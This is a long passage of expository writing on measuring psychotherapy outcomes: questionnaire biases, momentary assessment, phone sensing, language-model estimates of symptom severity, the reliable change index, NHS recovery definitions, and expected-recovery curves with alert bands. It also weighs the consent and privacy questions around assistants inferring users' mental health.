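| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 6 months | 2 | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 12 months | 2 | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

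This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that questions are harmless, because none of the trials tested monitoring alone. In several, a nurse looked at the data and contacted patients who were getting worse, while others added coaching or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. This extra help could have offset any harm from the monitoring. The review also found no trials of ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer brief questions several times a day, so the review's results can't be extended to such frequent questioning.

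There is little direct evidence on harm. Astill Wright (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, reviewed 77 studies, only 15 of which reported adverse events. In the pooled results, about 4% of participants had added burden or stress and about 2% had worsening mood. These people had illnesses that come and go, so some would have got worse anyway, and the studies that reported no adverse events may have missed other cases.

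A proper test would randomly assign people to answer questions regularly or not at all, and give neither group any other help. At the end, researchers would compare the groups on something other than the repeated questionnaire, such as hospital admissions or an interview by a clinician who doesn't know which group each person was in.

### Answers written for a reader

Clients know that somebody will read their answers. Amy tried to work out how the researchers would analyse hers and "in what clinical scheme I would fit". June was afraid that a reader would build a profile proving she was mad, so she tried to control what the reader would conclude. She circled two numbers and joined them, wrote explanations in the margins, and drew extra scales to answer separately for her work and her private life. She was trying to be honest, but a computer that recorded only the numbers would have lost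 most of what she meant.

Hovland's patients also used the form to send messages. One, Marie, said she would never criticise her therapist face to face, but "on the tablet it is, in a way, allowed". Another, Ole, wanted his answers to be accurate so that his therapist could find the right things to talk about. Marie also pictured the scale from 1 to 7 as a ladder with something very good at the top, and found it hard to let herself climb that high, so her answers stayed near the bottom.

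McAleavey and colleagues use the term "motivated responding" for altering an answer to serve a goal, such as steering the treatment or managing the impression one makes. Hovland's interviews offer better evidence of steering than of impression management. The patients described trying to get a message across, while a clinician suspected that some answered strategically or showed only their polite side. But the few patients who volunteered to discuss a questionnaire may not be the ones most likely to manipulate their answers. An answer meant for the therapist can also be more truthful than what the client would say aloud, as Marie's criticism was.

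Distrust gives clients a reason to be less open. Solstad, Castonguay and Moltu (2019), in *Patients' experiences with routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback systems*, brought together earlier interview studies and found that patients worried about why services wanted their scores and needed reassurance that the scores would be used for their benefit. A client has a reason to overstate her symptoms if she thinks a low score will end her treatment, or to understate them if she fears being sent to hospital. Pressure from the service can strengthen either motive.

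Researchers could detect this by randomly assigning clients to have their answers seen by their therapist or only by a researcher, and truthfully telling them which. If the averages differ, clients' answers depend on who they expect to read them. With a single client, the therapist can ask what they meant by an answer. Hovland's patients saw discussing mismatches between the report and their own experience as a natural part of the session.

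### What a control group can and can't remove

Random assignment to treatment or no treatment solves several of these problems. If both groups joined because their scores were high, both should regress by the same amount on average. If both fill in the same questionnaire on the same days, initial elevation and growing familiarity should affect them equally. Suppose the treated group's average falls by 7 points and the untreated group's by 5. Those 5 points may combine regression, natural recovery, high first answers and some benefit from being asked. Researchers can subtract 5 from 7 to attribute 2 points to the treatment without knowing how much each of these contributed. Shrout and colleagues point out that initial elevation may also explain some of the apparent placebo effect in control groups.

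Subtracting the untreated group's change removes only what affects both groups equally. Therapy often teaches people to see their symptoms differently, so it can cause a response shift that the untreated group doesn't have. Clients who like their therapist may report extra progress out of gratitude, while people on a waiting list may stress how much they still need help. Randomly assigning users to two versions of an AI assistant would have the same weakness. It would cancel out the effect of signing up in a bad week, but if one version was more charming, its users might give more favorable answers without being any happier.

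Trials of the questioning itself are also hard to interpret. If the control group answers nothing until the end, its members are answering for the first time while the monitored group has answered many times. In Anvari's experiment, having answered just once before made a difference of 0.33 in anxiety, more than twice the average effect that de Jong and colleagues found for progress feedback. Trials of feedback can avoid this problem by giving every client the questionnaires and showing the scores to only some of the therapists, but they can't measure the effect of the questioning because every client is questioned.

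## Continuous signals from phones, sensors and conversation text

Most of the questionnaires described so far require people to sum up a week or two from memory, and each one takes time to fill in. To get more detail, researchers have asked people short questions several times a day. They have also tried to do without questions, by collecting data from phones and watches or by estimating symptom scores from what people say. An AI assistant already has its users' text, so a developer could try the last approach at very little cost.

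### Asking several times a day

In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people report how they are at that moment, wherever they are. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes two kinds of schedule. A phone can prompt people at set or random times, for example once every three to four hours, or people can start a report themselves when a particular event occurs, such as smoking a cigarette.

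In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*, Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) prompted 107 people three times a day to rate how good, energetic and stressed they felt, each from 0 to 100. Participants also rated their sleep in the morning, and their social contacts, activity and food in the evening.

Someone who feels low every morning but recovers by lunchtime can give the same answer on the PHQ-9 as someone who feels low all day, because both have been low "nearly every day". EMA can distinguish the two and show whether the low mornings follow bad nights. EMA ratings from 0 to 100 also measure intensity, so they could have shown the improvement in the patient in Ching's study whose symptoms had become less intense but no less frequent.

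The main weakness of EMA is that people skip prompts. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies of adults with diagnosed mental disorders, and the response rate averaged 75% in the 47 studies that reported one. Other reviews found rates of 74% among young people with mental health problems (*Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*) and 79% among cancer patients (*Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*). The cancer review estimates that the rate in a new study could be anywhere from 49% to 93%. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 adults answered 63% of their surveys over nine days, possibly because they received 11.5 a day. Their response rates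 were lower at weekends.

Machleid and colleagues found that people answered less often in studies with more prompts per day, while the number of questions per prompt made no detectable difference. A developer who wants ten answers a day would probably get more of them by asking all ten questions at once, though this loses the detail that makes EMA useful. Payment also raises response rates. Of the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm*, 83.5% offered money, sometimes with a bonus for answering 80% of prompts. Unpaid app users would probably answer less.

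Machleid and colleagues also list burdens of tracking symptoms, including anxiety about choosing the "wrong" answer, guilt about missed prompts, and boredom or fatigue.

### From phone data to a depression score

Passive sensing avoids these burdens because people don't have to answer anything. Participants in Terhorst and colleagues' study also installed an app that recorded when they unlocked their phones, which apps they used, whom they called and where they went.

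Software then turned these records into daily "features". To find the places that mattered to a person, it took the GPS points recorded while the phone was almost stationary, grouped nearby points, and kept the places where the phone had stayed for at least ten minutes. From these it calculated features such as the hours spent at the most-visited place, usually home. Another feature, normalized entropy, measures how evenly people divide their time between places:

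normalized entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln N

where p is the share of time spent at each place and N is the number of places. Someone who spends 12 hours at home and 12 at work gets the maximum of 1. Someone who spends 23 hours at home and one at a shop gets 0.25.

The researchers averaged each feature over 14 days and paired it with the person's PHQ-8 score for the same 14 days. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm. They then fitted a regression model, which weights each feature so that the sum comes as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. Many other studies use machine-learning models that can find more complicated patterns. Once trained, a model can estimate a score from the phone data alone.

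No single feature is very informative. Longer screen time correlated with higher depression scores (r = 0.37). A meta-analysis that Terhorst and colleagues cite found a correlation of −0.25 for distance travelled and only 0.10 for time at home, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in depression scores. The sensing features together explained 20% of the variation, the EMA ratings explained 35%, and the two combined explained 45%. The sensors therefore added some information to the ratings, but the researchers chose the features and measured the fit on the same 107 people, most of them young women with few symptoms. The model would probably fit other people less well.

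### Accuracy on new people

Published accuracy figures are often high. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) found four long-term studies that reported 81–91% accuracy for depression. Such figures mean little unless we know how common depression was in the sample. Only 18.7% of Terhorst's participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so a model that classified everyone as "not depressed" would have been right 81% of the time.

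Most of the studies were also small and short. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 of them. The median sample was about 60 people, 19 studies collected data for a week or less, and only one tested its model on an independent sample.

A fairer test leaves each person out of the training data and then predicts that person's score. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* did this with three sets of data:

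| Data used | Correct on depression | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phone sensing only | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| The student's survey answers from the past week | 68.5% | 0.74 |
| Both | 73.1% | 0.80 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen depressed student above a randomly chosen student who isn't depressed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sensing did better than guessing but slightly worse than a week of earlier answers. Similarly, in research on depression around childbirth, *A review of the application of digital phenotyping* found that the more successful models often used background information and self-reported symptoms as well as phone data.

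Applying a model to a new dataset is harder still. GLOBEM, a benchmark from the early 2020s, tested 18 algorithms on four datasets. *PULSE* (2026) reports that many of GLOBEM's results were near chance when models trained on one dataset were used to detect depression in another, and that pooling datasets helped only sometimes in a separate study. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites another study in which GPS-based prediction worked much worse in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. This is unsurprising, since people may stay home for a week because of depression, flu or a deadline, and how common each reason is differs between groups.

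To monitor treatment, a model must also track changes within one person. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* reports that its models, trained on outpatients and mostly healthy people, can distinguish between people but don't predict how one person will change. Of the nine studies in Amin's review, all lasting at least 12 weeks, only one distinguished worsening, relapse and recovery. Models tailored to the individual do somewhat better. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* describes one that used EMA and phone sensor data from 65 people. Its error on a two-question depression score was 25% lower than a simple baseline's for the same day, but only 12% lower for the next day.

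Larger datasets may improve accuracy. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes up to 12 months of iPhone and Apple Watch data from more than 4,000 people. Its initial findings concern symptom trajectories and participation, not accuracy.

### Estimating symptoms from what people say

Language models can read a transcript and estimate how the speaker would score on a questionnaire. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, tested 11 models on recordings of 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Participants sat in a private room and spent an average of seven and a half minutes answering on-screen questions about their lives and the effects of 9/11. They also filled in the PTSD Checklist, a 17-item scale of post-traumatic stress,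 and the models estimated their scores from the transcripts.

On 187 of the transcripts, estimates from GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, correlated at 0.59 with the questionnaire scores. Two clinical psychology graduate students who read the same transcripts reached 0.44, although they had practised on 70 others and seen the correct scores for those. GPT-5's result is impressive for a few minutes of speech, but it doesn't show that the model assesses patients better than a clinician, who can ask follow-up questions and isn't trying to guess a questionnaire total. The 187 transcripts also seem to have been easier than average for GPT-5. Its correlation in the wider sample was between 0.44 and 0.52, depending on the set-up.

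Each participant spoke only once, so the study couldn't test whether a model would notice someone getting better or worse. Li, He and Wu (2026) tested this in *LONGCOUNSEL-8*. Real transcripts with a depression score for every session are rarely public, so they generated 7,749 synthetic courses of counselling, each with five sessions. They based the clients' backgrounds on real cases and took the sequences of depression scores from different real people. One language model played the counsellor and another played the client. The researchers had set the client's PHQ-8 symptoms in advance, so they knew how much each client had changed.

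They ran five existing methods in nine configurations. On the main dataset, the estimates for single sessions were off by 2.6 to 3.3 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 24. Always guessing the typical score would have been off by 3.9, so the transcripts were informative. But none of the methods beat a baseline that always predicted no change between sessions. The baseline was off by 2.5 points and the best method by 2.7. Much of the difficulty is arithmetic:

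estimated change = true change + (error in the later score − error in the earlier score)

A method that is 3 points too high at both measurements still gets the change right. If it is 3 points too high at the first and 3 points too low at the second, it shows a 6-point improvement that never happened.

The no-change baseline is hard to beat on average error, because half of the simulated clients were stable, but it can never detect a deterioration. When a client's score moved by five points or more, methods that used only the current session got the direction right 72–83% of the time. They were much worse at detecting when a client's score crossed the usual cutoff of 10. No configuration detected more than a third of these crossings on the main dataset, or more than 40% on a second one.

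The methods were worse at detecting improvement when they were also given earlier sessions. For clients who improved by about seven points, one method's average estimate of the improvement was 3.4 points without the earlier sessions and 1.2 points with them. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions kept the later symptom estimates high. An assistant that remembers a user's worst month could likewise underestimate how much the user has improved since.

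Real people may be harder to score than these synthetic clients, which were instructed to show their symptoms through particular cues. The conversations in both studies were also about the speaker's life, so they revealed much more about the speaker than a request for an assistant to fix a spreadsheet would.

### Why the estimates inherit the questionnaires' faults

A depression score calculated from sensor data usually still depends on self-report, because the model learned what depression looks like from questionnaires. Enthusiasts often describe sensor data as an objective alternative to self-report, which may be true of a step count but usually isn't true of a score like this. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) used GLOBEM data from 497 students, with a weekly four-question survey and an end-of-term BDI-II as ground truth,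 so a model's accuracy on this data is how well it agrees with those surveys.

Random survey errors make a model look less accurate than it is, but in a large sample they mostly cancel out during training. Systematic errors are worse because the model learns them. If people's first answers are too high, as in Shrout's experiments, a model can learn to treat whatever people do in their first week of a study as a sign of distress. Training a model on the PHQ-9 also doesn't teach it to detect problems that the PHQ-9 leaves out, such as fear for a mother at home.

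In *LONGCOUNSEL-8*, simulated clients with severe depression overstated their symptoms when they filled in the questionnaire themselves, and Li and colleagues warn that models trained on those answers may also overstate symptoms. The researchers could see the bias only because they had set the clients' true scores, which nobody can do with real people.

An estimate can also be tested against something other than the questionnaire. Kaliosis and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which had not been trained on their participants' scores. Among people with the same current questionnaire score, those with higher GPT-5 estimates tended to score slightly higher about a year later (a partial correlation of 0.13) and to have slightly higher mental healthcare costs (0.09). The transcripts therefore added some information, but this doesn't prove they revealed anything the questionnaire can't measure, since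 two imperfect measures of the same condition usually predict better than one. Costs also depend on access to care as well as need.

### Consent and privacy

A client who fills in a questionnaire sees each question and can leave it blank. With passive sensing, people agree once, when they install the app, and the measurement continues even if they forget it. Terhorst's participants at least knew what the app was for. Someone who turns on location for a map, or asks an assistant for help with an awkward email, has not agreed to a depression assessment. Estimating a depression score from that data creates new health information about them. If they never see the score, they can't object to it as Hovland's patients could when a report didn't match their experience.

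Removing names protects privacy only to a limited extent, because a location record shows where someone sleeps and a transcript may describe their family and job. Call logs also include people who never joined the study. Only six of the 42 studies in Shen's review reported anonymising their data.

Privacy also makes it harder to check whether the models work. Kaliosis and colleagues release their data only on request and after anonymisation, and Li and colleagues turned to synthetic clients partly because real transcripts are hard to share. The models may also serve some groups poorly, even with their consent. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* points out that sensor data are missing more often for some social and demographic groups than for others, and that published models rarely account for this.

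Machleid and colleagues suggest that some patients will see close monitoring as an intrusion and others as a safety net. This is a good reason to make monitoring a separate choice that patients can reverse without losing the rest of the service.

### Whether acting on the signals helps

Machleid and colleagues also pooled randomised trials in which remotely collected answers were meant to guide treatment. In five trials with 423 people, the effect on depressive symptoms was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.36. Quality of life didn't improve either. Manic symptoms fell by 0.80 standard deviations in four trials, but this result is doubtful. Neither of the two trials in people with bipolar disorder found a significant effect on its own, and Astill Wright and colleagues estimated an effect on mania of only −0.16 in their meta-analysis of mood monitoring.

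In one of those bipolar trials, patients rated their symptoms on a phone for nine months and received automated predictions of their future mood. An exploratory analysis found that these patients were more likely to relapse into depression than those in usual care.

The results may depend on what people do with the answers. *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect* describes a trial with 102 outpatients taking medication for depression. Some monitored themselves for six weeks and had weekly feedback sessions about positive emotions in their daily lives, which was associated with a fall in depressive symptoms. *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules* (Bastiaansen, Ornée and colleagues, 2022) later tested self-monitoring with personalised feedback as an addition to regular care. *Patients’ experience of an ecological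 momentary intervention involving self-monitoring and personalized feedback* (Folkersma, Veerman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the trial found no statistical evidence of added benefit. In *A Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Workplace Mental Health*, working adults in Hong Kong became less distressed over four weeks, but their app combined the questions with help for managing stress, so the improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone.

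Patients entered their own symptoms in all nine trials that Machleid and colleagues pooled, so the trials can't show whether acting on sensor data or conversation text alone helps. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (Schiepek and Wackernagel, 2026) describes a trial now under way that won't settle this either, because it compares hypnotherapy with and without regular discussion of patients' daily self-ratings. Therapists look for unstable periods in the ratings rather than comparing patients with an expected curve. The researchers regard these periods as a sign that a patient's usual pattern is about to change. They plan to enrol 100 patients, had enrolled 22 when they published the protocol, and expect results in 2027.

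## Deciding whether one person has really changed

A PHQ-9 score that falls from 16 to 11 may mean that the client is less depressed, or only that the questionnaire is imprecise. To decide which, many services use a method that the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues introduced in 1984. Jacobson and Truax (1991) set out its standard form in *Clinical Significance*, where they objected to trials that reported only average results. If everyone treated in a weight-loss trial loses about two pounds and the control group loses nothing, the effect size can be very large although nobody has benefited much. An average also doesn't show how many people improved.

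They therefore proposed two tests for each client. The first is whether the score has changed by more than measurement error would plausibly produce, which is called reliable change. The second is whether the score has moved from the range typical of patients into the range typical of the general population. A client who passes both has made a clinically significant change.

### The reliable change index

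The calculation starts from the questionnaire's reliability, r, which runs from 0 (scores are pure noise) to 1 (scores contain no random error). The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in a single score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores in a suitable group, such as patients before treatment. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is larger:

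standard error of the difference = SEM × √2

The reliable change index divides the client's change by this figure:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ standard error of the difference

If the client's condition hasn't changed and the errors follow a bell curve, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases. A value outside that range counts as reliable change. Multiplying the standard error of the difference by 1.96 gives the same threshold in points, and many writers also call this threshold the reliable change index.

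For the PHQ-9, suppose the SD is 6 and the reliability is 0.85. This SD is realistic, as *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) reports SDs of 5.8 and 5.7 for patients entering two British depression trials. The SEM is then 6 × √0.15, or 2.32 points, and the standard error of the difference is 3.29. The threshold is 1.96 × 3.29, or about 6.4 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a client's score has to change by at least 7 points to reach it.

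### The cut-off between patients and the general population

Jacobson and Truax offered three ways to draw the line. Cut-off *a* lies two standard deviations from the patients' average, in the healthy direction. Cut-off *b* lies two standard deviations from the general population's average, in the unhealthy direction. Cut-off *c* is the point equally far from both averages, counted in each group's own standard deviations:

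c = (SD of population × mean of patients + SD of patients × mean of population) ÷ (SD of patients + SD of population)

If patients averaged 16 with an SD of 6, and the general population averaged 3 with an SD of 4, *c* would be (4 × 16 + 6 × 3) ÷ 10, or 8.2. If the two SDs are equal, *c* is halfway between the two averages. On the OQ-45, the community average is 45 and the outpatient average is 81, so the halfway point is 63. The clinical range starts at 64.

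The three methods can give very different cut-offs. For 30 couples in marital therapy, Jacobson and Truax calculated cut-offs on the same satisfaction scale of 105.2 using *a*, 79.4 using *b* and 96.5 using *c*. They usually preferred *c* when the two groups' scores overlap, but here they chose *a* because the sample of ordinary married people included some unhappy couples, which made *c* too easy to reach. *Reliable and clinically significant change*, a guide on the website of the psychotherapy researcher Chris Evans, now keeps only *c* and calls the other two meaningless. For the PHQ-9, services generally use the recommended cut-off of 10 instead of calculating one.

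### Sorting clients into categories

With a threshold of 6.4 points and a cut-off of 10, five clients would come out as follows:

| PHQ-9 scores | Index | Reliable change? | Below 10 at the end? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 9 | −2.13 | Yes | Yes | Recovered |
| 22 to 14 | −2.43 | Yes | No | Improved |
| 16 to 11 | −1.52 | No | No | Unchanged |
| 10 to 9 | −0.30 | No | Yes | Unchanged |
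| 10 to 17 | 2.13 | Yes | No | Deteriorated |

The client who went from 10 to 9 shows why both tests are needed. She crossed the cut-off, but a one-point change could easily be noise. Samira finished therapy with a reliable improvement and a GAD-7 score of 10. She would count as improved but not recovered, because England's cut-off on that scale is 8.

A "reliable" change is one that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain. A client who starts therapy at a real but temporary low can still show a reliable improvement through regression to the mean, with no help from the therapist.

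### How England's talking-therapy service counts recovery

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018, updated 2024) sets thresholds for a dozen questionnaires. The table compares its thresholds for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with those for the OQ-45. De Jong and colleagues count a rise of 14 points or more on the OQ-45 as deterioration.

| Questionnaire | Clinical range starts at | Reliable change | Share of the scale's range |
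|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 10 | 6 points | 22% |
| GAD-7 | 8 | 4 points | 19% |
| OQ-45 | 64 | 14 points | 8% |

The OQ-45 figure is a smaller share of the range partly because random errors cancel out better over 45 questions than over seven or nine. *Enhancing recovery rates* (Gyani, Shafran and colleagues, 2013) gives calculated thresholds of 5.20 for the PHQ-9 and 3.53 for the GAD-7, which match the English figures of 6 and 4 when rounded up to whole points. A fall from 16 to 10 is therefore reliable in England but would not be under the worked example's assumptions.

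The service reports three results, normally using a depression scale and an anxiety scale together:

- **Recovery:** the patient starts in the clinical range on at least one scale and ends below the cut-off on both.
- **Reliable improvement:** at least one score falls reliably and the other doesn't reliably rise.
- **Reliable recovery:** the patient meets both definitions.

The default anxiety scale is the GAD-7, but patients with conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder or panic disorder should fill in a more specific one. Patients with no final scores count as not recovered.

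Services originally reported only recovery. Gyani and colleagues added reliable recovery because a patient could count as recovered after moving from just above a cut-off to just below it. Among 19,395 patients in the programme's first year, 40.3% recovered reliably, 63.7% improved reliably and 6.6% deteriorated reliably. In December 2025, the rates were 48.6% for recovery, 45.8% for reliable recovery and 66.5% for reliable improvement (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors*, 2026). Of that month's 23,613 recoveries, 1,351, or about 6%, came without a reliable improvement. Requiring reliable improvement therefore lowers the national recovery rate only slightly, though it may matter more if a service has a reason to favour patients near the cut-off.

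The recovery rates leave out anyone who starts below both cut-offs. Gyani and colleagues found 3,759 such patients, and 1,024 of them had starting scores so low that a reliable improvement was impossible.

### Which reliability figure to use

The threshold depends heavily on the questionnaire's reliability (r). With an SD of 6, the threshold is 5.3 points at a reliability of 0.90, 7.4 at 0.80 and 9.1 at 0.70. Researchers can defend quite different values of r for the same questionnaire because they measure reliability in two ways.

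Gyani and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers agree within one sitting. Alpha is easy to obtain, but it misses errors that affect the whole form. If a client fills in the PHQ-9 after a terrible night and remembers the whole fortnight as worse than it was, all nine answers may rise together, and alpha counts this as consistency. Test–retest reliability, the correlation between scores on two occasions, reflects such errors, but it also counts any real change between the occasions as error, which makes the threshold too high.

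Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, discusses an early version of a critique by the psychologist Andrew McAleavey, who accepts only test–retest reliability estimates from short intervals. Blampied replies that this would rule out the index for the many scales that lack a suitable estimate, but he leaves the choice open and asks measurement experts for guidance. McAleavey has the better argument in principle, because the index compares two occasions and alpha is calculated from only one. However, test–retest correlations don't detect a shift that affects everyone equally, such as the drop after a first questionnaire in Shrout's experiments.

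The SD also varies between groups. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* points out that researchers who estimate these figures from their own samples get different thresholds. Two clinics could then report different improvement rates for identical clients, so anyone comparing the rates should first check that both clinics used the same threshold.

### Real changes that the index misses

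*When (not) to rely on the reliable change index* (McAleavey, 2024) concludes that the index is "rarely the best available method", partly because it often misses real change. The article's supplement (2023) gives figures for the PHQ-9, using the English threshold of 5.2. A client whose true score falls by 3 points has a 21% chance of showing a reliable improvement. The chance is 86% for a true fall of 8 points but only 48% for a fall of 5, so about half of the clients who improve by 5 points would be recorded as unchanged.

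The supplement also gives the chance that an observed fall reflects a real fall of some size, which is 77% for an observed fall of 2 points and 97% for one of 5 points. These percentages assume that improvement and deterioration were equally plausible beforehand, and they are too high for someone who first answered in an unusually bad week. Even so, the client who went from 16 to 11 has probably improved, and "unchanged" is the wrong word for her. Blampied calls this category "indeterminate", as Jacobson's group did in 1984. That name is more accurate, but it still covers both a fall of 5 points and a rise of 5 points.

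Categories lose information in other ways too. By the English thresholds, a fall from 16 to 10 counts as an improvement, but a fall from 15 to 10 does not. A client who goes from 27 to 10 has only "improved", while one who goes from 16 to 9 has "recovered". Jacobson and Truax recognised this problem and drew a band of uncertainty around their cut-off, as wide on each side as a reliable change. Fourteen of their 30 couples (47%) fell inside the band and could not be classified. Another 20% had recovered, and the remaining 33% were unchanged or worse.

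Changes that pass the threshold tend to look bigger than they are, because measurement error in the same direction as the change helps a score to pass. In a simulation of 50,000 people in McAleavey's supplement, reliable improvements overstated the true improvement by an average of 5.4 points, on a scale where true scores had an SD of 10. The next score therefore tends to slip back, and the client and therapist may look for a setback when there hasn't been one.

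Lowering the threshold would catch more real changes but also produce more false alarms. Even at 1.96, about 2.5% of people whose condition is stable will appear to have reliably deteriorated. In a clinic with 200 stable clients, that is five people, and a therapist can talk to each of them. Among a million stable users of an AI assistant, it would be 25,000, even if each user's scores were compared only once.

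Blampied's defence is mainly practical. Anyone can calculate the index by hand, no alternative is generally accepted, and more complicated methods often give similar results. Using the index also makes researchers look at individuals as well as averages. Blampied adds that nobody should change or end a therapy because of the index alone, and that a more lenient criterion is appropriate for severe chronic conditions, in which few clients would reach 1.96. This is a reasonable case for using the index to summarise a service's results, but a weaker one for using it to make decisions about one client, because a therapist who waits for reliable deterioration will miss many clients who are really getting worse.

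### Asking patients how much change matters

A change can be reliable and still too small to matter to the patient. The minimal important difference is the smallest change in score that patients notice as a benefit. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues estimated it from the two trials, in which 1,122 patients filled in the questionnaires and said whether they felt better than at their last assessment. The change at which a patient had a 50% chance of feeling better averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, both below the English thresholds for reliable change.

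The change needed depended strongly on the patient's starting score. Patients with very mild depression needed no change, while those at the maximum PHQ-9 score of 27 needed a fall of 14 points. Those who started at 16 needed a fall of 5, so the client who went from 16 to 11 has about an even chance of saying that she feels better. In 28% of PHQ-9 assessments, the estimate did not match what the patient reported.

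Researchers disagree about using the minimal important difference to classify individuals because it can be smaller than the measurement error. Hays and Peipert (2020), in *Key issues in identifying responders to treatment*, treat it as a standard for judging differences between groups. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, argue that the threshold for meaningful change in one person should be at least as large as the smallest statistically significant change.

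The same three researchers had earlier proposed a "likely change index", which keeps Jacobson and Truax's formula but uses a lower confidence level. At 68% confidence, a PHQ-9 change of 3 points counts as likely change, but about a third of people with no real change would also meet that threshold. Terluin (2022), in *Likely change indexes do not always index likely change*, saw no need for the index. The reply, *Minimally important changes do not always reflect minimally important change* (2023), made the same criticism of the minimal important difference.

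### Using every score

All of these thresholds use only two scores, which wastes data when a client in routine monitoring may have given twenty. McAleavey's supplement gives the example of a boy called Mac, who measures 98 cm one month and 99 cm the next. Repeated measurements of his classmates vary enough that a difference has to exceed 1.39 cm to be reliable, so a 1 cm difference isn't enough to confirm that Mac has grown. Measuring him five times on each occasion would lower the threshold to 0.69 cm. Similarly, averaging two PHQ-9 scores before treatment and two after it would reduce the 6.4-point threshold to about 4.6, if the errors were independent. A fall in the average from 16 to 11 would then be reliable.

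Statistical models can use the whole series of scores. Suppose one client scores 16, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11 over six sessions, and another scores 16, 9, 17, 10, 18 and 11. The index gives the same result for both because both go from 16 to 11. A multilevel model estimates a typical course for all clients and each client's departure from it. The best-fitting straight line falls by 1 point per session for the first client but only about 0.14 for the second, so the model would estimate more improvement for the first. These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of recovery, and a straight-line model may obscure a sudden deterioration. Blampied wrote in 2022 that such methods may be useful to researchers with large samples but were too new to have had much testing, and doubted that practitioners would ever use them directly. Clinic software could do the calculation for them, since it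 already stores every score.

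## Predicting recovery and flagging clients who fall behind

The reliable change index compares a client's score only with her own earlier score. If a client starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and still scores 16 after ten sessions, the index classes her as unchanged, even if most people who started at 16 had improved by then. An expected-treatment-response curve, like the one in Samira's therapy, compares her with earlier clients.

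### Building the curve

One approach is to group past clients by similar starting scores and draw a curve for each group. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* presents such charts for MyLifeTracker, a questionnaire for young people on which higher scores are better. One chart is for girls aged 15 to 17 whose starting scores were between 21 and 30.

A statistical model can take more characteristics into account. Ramsperger, Witthöft and Bräscher (2024), in *Bridging the feedback implementation gap*, built one from the records of 3,758 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy at a German university clinic. In outline, the model is

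score = a + b × log₁₀(session number) + error

where a is the client's starting level, b is the client's rate of change (negative if symptoms ease), and the error is the distance between a single score and the client's own curve. The rate differs from client to client:

b = average rate + effects of the client's characteristics + individual remainder

Nobody knows a new client's individual remainder, so the prediction leaves it out.

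The model uses the logarithm of the session number because clients on average improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The base-10 logarithms of 1, 10 and 100 are 0, 1 and 2, so the model predicts as much improvement between sessions 1 and 10 as between sessions 10 and 100.

Ramsperger and colleagues began with 41 characteristics and kept the five that best predicted improvement. The strongest predictor was initial severity, with patients who began with worse scores improving more, which regression to the mean would partly explain. Motivated patients also improved more, while those with a personality disorder, previous inpatient treatment or several diagnoses improved less. Together, the five characteristics explained 38% of the variation in improvement, so the curve is only a rough forecast for any one person.

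The forecast therefore needs a tolerance band. Suppose the model gives a client a = 16 and b = −5 on the PHQ-9, and similar clients' scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A band covering the middle 50% of scores extends 2.7 points above the curve, and one covering the middle 90% extends 6.6 points.

| Session | Expected score | Alert above, with a 50% band | Alert above, with a 90% band |
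|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 16.1 |

If this client's score stays at 16, the narrow band triggers an alert at session 4 and the wide band at session 21. The narrow band triggers sooner because, at any given session, about a quarter of similar clients would be above its upper limit, compared with 5% for the wide band.

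A system can also combine the curve with a test of reliable change. The MyLifeTracker charts have a yellow line one standard deviation below the expected course, and about 16% of clients would fall below it. A red line marks reliable deterioration, 18.27 points below the client's first score. A client who fails to improve can reach the yellow line without reaching the red one.

### The coloured signals of the OQ system

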